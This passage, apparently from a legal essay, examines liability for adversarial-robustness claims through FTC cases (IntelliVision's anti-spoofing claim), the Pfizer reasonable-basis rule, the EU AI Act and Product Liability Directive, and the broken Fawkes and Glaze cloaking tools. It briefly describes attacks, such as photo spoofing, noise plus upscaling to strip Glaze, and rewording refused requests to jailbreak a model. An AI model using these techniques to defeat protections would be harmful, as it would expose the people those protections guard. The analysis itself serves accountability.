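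Petco, a pet shop chain, settled a similar case in 2004. It had assured customers that "no one except you can access" the information they entered. The FTC alleged that a hacker had reached unencrypted card numbers, and that simple, readily available defenses would have blocked such attacks.

In both cases the FTC stressed that the attacks were commonly known. When it announced the Guess settlement, it pointed businesses to two public lists of the most critical security flaws. The 2019 guidelines on adversarial examples are a comparable list of known ways a defense can fail.

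The analogy is limited because programmers knew how to stop SQL injection, but nobody knows how to make an image classifier fully robust. Selling a classifier that adversarial examples can fool is therefore not careless in itself. Promising that nothing can fool it is much closer to what Guess and Petco did.

### IntelliVision's anti-spoofing claim

IntelliVision made such a promise about facial recognition software it sold, which other firms built into a home security system and a smart-home control panel, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. Residents scanned their faces to gain access. The obvious attack is to hold up a photograph of a resident, but IntelliVision's website said its anti-spoofing technology ensured that the system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image."

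The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's tests were not sufficient to support this unqualified claim. It charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked support for it when it made the claim. The complaint does not describe anyone fooling the system. Other charges concerned accuracy, training data, and racial and gender bias.

The FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024. The FTC reported that its commissioners approved the final order 5–0, and Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* dates the order to 8 January 2025. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. It bars the company from making claims about accuracy or spoofing without "competent and reliable testing", which the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) defines as objective testing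 by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. The company must also keep a record of anything that calls its results into question. If Sabre's developers had been under such an order and had noticed that 92.66 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was impossible, they would have had to record it.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that because IntelliVision had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias, it had to be able to support every reasonable meaning consumers might give the phrase. "90 percent robust" is also ambiguous. A researcher would take it to mean accuracy under a stated attack, but a buyer could easily think the product stops nine attackers in ten.

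All three cases ended in settlements. The companies did not have to admit breaking the law, and no court tested the allegations, so the cases show what the FTC considers deceptive but do not bind a judge in a negligence suit. The final orders do bind the companies, and according to the FTC, each violation of IntelliVision's order could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

### The reasonable-basis rule

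The charge that a company lacked support for its claim comes from a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (BBB National Programs, 2021) recounts that the FTC concluded consumers should not have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works as advertised. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a performance claim before making it. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that a claim without such a basis would break the law even if it was true. Clifford similarly judged the shipowner guilty even if his ship arrived safely.

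The FTC (1984) restated the rule in a policy statement that lists six factors for deciding how much evidence a claim needs. The table applies them to an invented advertising claim that a face-recognition door lock "stays 90 percent accurate under attack".

| Pfizer factor | Application to the 90 percent figure |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | An exact number suggests a measurement, and "under attack" with no threat model suggests attacks in general |
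| Product | A lock protects a home, and buyers cannot test its robustness themselves |
| Consequences if the claim is false | A burglar gets in, or the owner gives up a better lock |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Buyers can compare locks, so the FTC should not demand proof so costly that nobody publishes a figure |
| Cost of the evidence | An adaptive attack may take days or weeks of skilled work, which is little for a product on general sale |
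| What experts consider reasonable | An attack on the whole system by people who know how it works, with checks that the attack itself is working |

The first three factors and the last favor requiring strong evidence, and the cost does not weigh against it. A short PGD run would not be a reasonable basis for this advertisement. The factors resemble Learned Hand's comparison of burden and risk, but the FTC does not have to show that anyone was injured.

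Even a good attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. A company that measured 90 percent could safely advertise that the lock "stayed 90 percent accurate in our tests against these attacks", because the FTC expects a company that cites tests to have at least the support it advertises. The company would need a certified lower bound to promise 90 percent against every attack within a stated budget.

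A company must have a reasonable basis for a claim when it publishes the advertisement, and evidence that appears later cannot excuse the lack of one. The FTC may use later evidence to decide whether a case is worth bringing, and it often considers a complaint inappropriate if the claim has turned out to be true. Similarly, a later break of the defense does not prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis when it advertised.

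But the FTC can also charge that a claim was false, regardless of the date of the evidence. A developer who tested well and made an honest error could still have to withdraw the advertisement. Because good testing protects a company only against the charge of lacking support, the company also needs a suitably narrow claim to protect it against the charge of falsehood.

An academic paper about a free defense is not ordinarily an advertisement. But a company that copies the paper's figure into its marketing is making that claim itself, and needs its own reasons for believing it.

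### Technical standards as evidence in court

In a negligence suit, lawyers would probably argue over the published testing guidelines. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) studied 107 US cases involving industry standards. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to comply rarely established liability by itself. Courts mostly treated standards as evidence about particular facts, such as what an industry knew and what it could have done.

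In the Mississippi case *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. By the same reasoning, the February 2019 guidelines cannot prove what the ICLR developers should have known in October 2017. An expert would have to rely on earlier papers, such as the one in which Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors. For a defense released in 2026, the guidelines are strong evidence of what its developer should have known.

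Courts have been more willing to use later standards to show what was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the injured side use one as evidence that a safer design had been possible. A lawyer might likewise cite AutoAttack, from 2020, to argue that a developer could have run a stronger test in 2019. That alone would not establish negligence. In *Roe*, dyeing the phenol was also feasible, but Dr Graham had no reason to think it necessary.

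The developer could object that the guidelines do not apply. Some courts have excluded workplace safety rules from cases against manufacturers because the rules are addressed to employers. The maker of an email assistant might similarly argue that guidelines written mainly for image classifiers do not cover its product. That objection would be fair against a test that depends on a perturbation budget, but weak against the advice to attack the whole system. The developer could also point out that the guidelines come from nine researchers, not a standards body. Courts have given weight to the formal process behind an international standard, and litigants have disputed whether the committee behind another represented its industry.

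A developer's own statements may hurt it more in court. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a court allowed expert opinions that a company had promoted its product as meeting a standard without testing whether it did. A seller who claimed to follow the 2019 guidelines but never ran an adaptive attack would face the same problem. Departing from an internal safety policy can also count as evidence of negligence if it increased the risk.

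Good test results do not always help the defendant. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a manufacturer sued in strict liability over a product's design cannot use compliance with industry standards to show that the product was safe. The court reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

The survey describes the arguments lawyers use but doesn't measure how often those arguments succeed, since Hurwitz and Lu do not present their cases as a complete or representative sample. They also disclose that ChatGPT drafted the survey from their case summaries and outline before Hurwitz revised it, so anyone relying on a particular case should read the decision.

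### Reasonable care or customary care

Choi argues that negligence law should examine the people who build AI systems as well as the systems themselves. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, an unpaid hobbyist must know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, just as a new driver must meet the same standard as a professional driver. Not knowing a commonly used technique is therefore no excuse, but a reasonable modeler does not have to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice.

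This distinction fits the broken defenses well. Averaging gradients over a defense's random choices was a common technique by late 2019, so misunderstanding it could not excuse Mixup Inference. BPDA did not exist as an attack in October 2017, and a reasonable developer did not have to invent it.

Choi then suggests that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better. Under that standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice, which can be that of a minority school of thought. Choi argues that AI methods change too quickly, and vary too much between uses, for courts to settle on a single reasonable practice. Experts would still have to state in court what their custom is, and obviously unacceptable practices could still lead to liability.

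Customary care would be too lenient a standard for testing defenses. In 2025 most developers of language-model defenses tested them against fixed sets of attacks, and a customary standard could have excused them all. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following custom would not be enough to excuse them. Deference to custom makes most sense where competent people disagree about what to do, as doctors may disagree about a treatment. Experts on adversarial examples have agreed since at least 2019 that developers should try to break their own defenses, but many developers have not done so properly. The customary standard also usually applies to licensed professions, which can discipline members for bad work, and Hurwitz and Lu note that computer science has no such licensing.

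### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples in its requirements for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in biometric identification and in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err.

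Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no perturbation budget, minimum accuracy or method of attack. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of applying these provisions while that work is unfinished. Once the EU has formally recognised a technical standard for the Act, a company that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

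The EU has delayed the duty because such standards were slow to arrive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most systems already on the market when the duty starts will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

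The amendment also adds a narrower rule, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the output, even when users try to get around them in reasonably foreseeable ways. The preamble also calls for providers to take reasonable corrective measures once someone reports a way around the safeguards. A provider who tested only with plain requests would have a weak case, because rewording a refused request is about the most foreseeable jailbreak.

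### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, a separate law, the Product Liability Directive of 2024, covers compensation for injuries. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the few US courts to consider the matter have mostly said that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one.

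Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court must presume a defect, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Article 15 could therefore matter in these cases once it applies. An attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

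The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states can restrict this state-of-the-art, or development-risk, defence in some circumstances. It resembles the excuse in *Roe* but is harder to establish, because Dr Graham only had to know what a competent anaesthetist knew. In a 1997 case on the same defence in the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation. A developer who reasonably missed an obscure but accessible paper could therefore be liable without being negligent.

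If the manufacturer keeps control of the software after the sale, for example by supplying updates, the defence covers only defects that remained undiscoverable throughout the period of control. A company that learns of a break but leaves its customers with the old version therefore cannot rely on having been unaware of the break when it sold the software.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally, but not purely financial losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An academic who publishes the code of a defense would therefore normally not be liable under the directive, while a company that builds the code into a product would be responsible for the whole product.

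### Fawkes and Glaze

Image-cloaking tools pose a harder problem, because an update cannot protect images that users have already published. Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, slightly alters photographs of a person's face. If a company collects the altered photographs and trains a facial recognition model on them, the model is supposed to learn a false version of the face and fail to recognise the person in ordinary photographs. Glaze, which members of the same group released in 2023, alters digital artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. With both tools, the users add the adversarial changes, and the opponent is whoever trains a model on the images.

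In 2021 Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr pointed out that a user alters a photograph once, but the change has to work against every later model. The opponent can store the photograph and wait for a better model, or use the freely available tool to produce altered images and train a model to recognize people in them. Both methods defeated Fawkes in their experiments. That year the Fawkes team released a new version after Microsoft's facial recognition service became resistant to the old one. The update could protect new photographs, but not those already collected.

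Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr reported in 2024 that simple methods also defeated Glaze and similar tools. One method adds random noise to the artwork and then runs it through a publicly available program that enlarges and sharpens images.

Glaze's developers had anticipated this kind of criticism. In their original paper, they acknowledged that a future method might overcome the tool and expose art it had previously protected, and they described Glaze as a necessary first step while artists waited for other protections. After the 2024 attack, they released an update intended to resist it, but this again could not help with images that others had already copied.

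The users would have little chance of compensation. Both tools are free and come from a university, and the FTC Act generally does not cover nonprofit institutions. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to products supplied outside commercial activity. In a US negligence suit, the user's loss would usually be of privacy or income, which courts are reluctant to compensate. Causation would be a further obstacle, because Glaze's failure harmed an artist only if they would not have posted the work without it.

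The standard of care does not depend on whether users can sue. In Choi's account, a hobbyist has to meet the same standard as a paid expert, so giving a tool away does not excuse weak testing. The developers owed users a serious attempt to break the protection with the methods then available and a clear warning that it might stop working, but they could not be expected to defeat methods that did not yet exist.

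The Fawkes paper did not adequately warn of the tool's limits. It reported at least 95 percent protection "regardless of how trackers train their models", but no experiment in 2020 could show that the protection would hold against later models. The phrase "against the training methods we tested" would have been accurate. Failing to foresee the particular models that later defeated the tool was an honest error.

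Glaze's developers gave the warning, which makes their conduct much easier to defend. They also tested countermeasures and reported that the tool worked more than 85 percent of the time despite them. But the warning concerned future methods, and both steps of the noise-and-enlarge attack used techniques that were public before Glaze came out. A more thorough search might have found the attack. Still, combining the two steps was not a standard test in early 2023, so overlooking it was closer to honest error than to negligence.

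Few artists see a warning in a research paper. Because publishing an image cannot be undone, the program should show the warning and the date of the latest tests before a user saves the protected image. When someone breaks the defense, the developers should tell users which versions are affected, so that users can decide whether to take down the images they still control.
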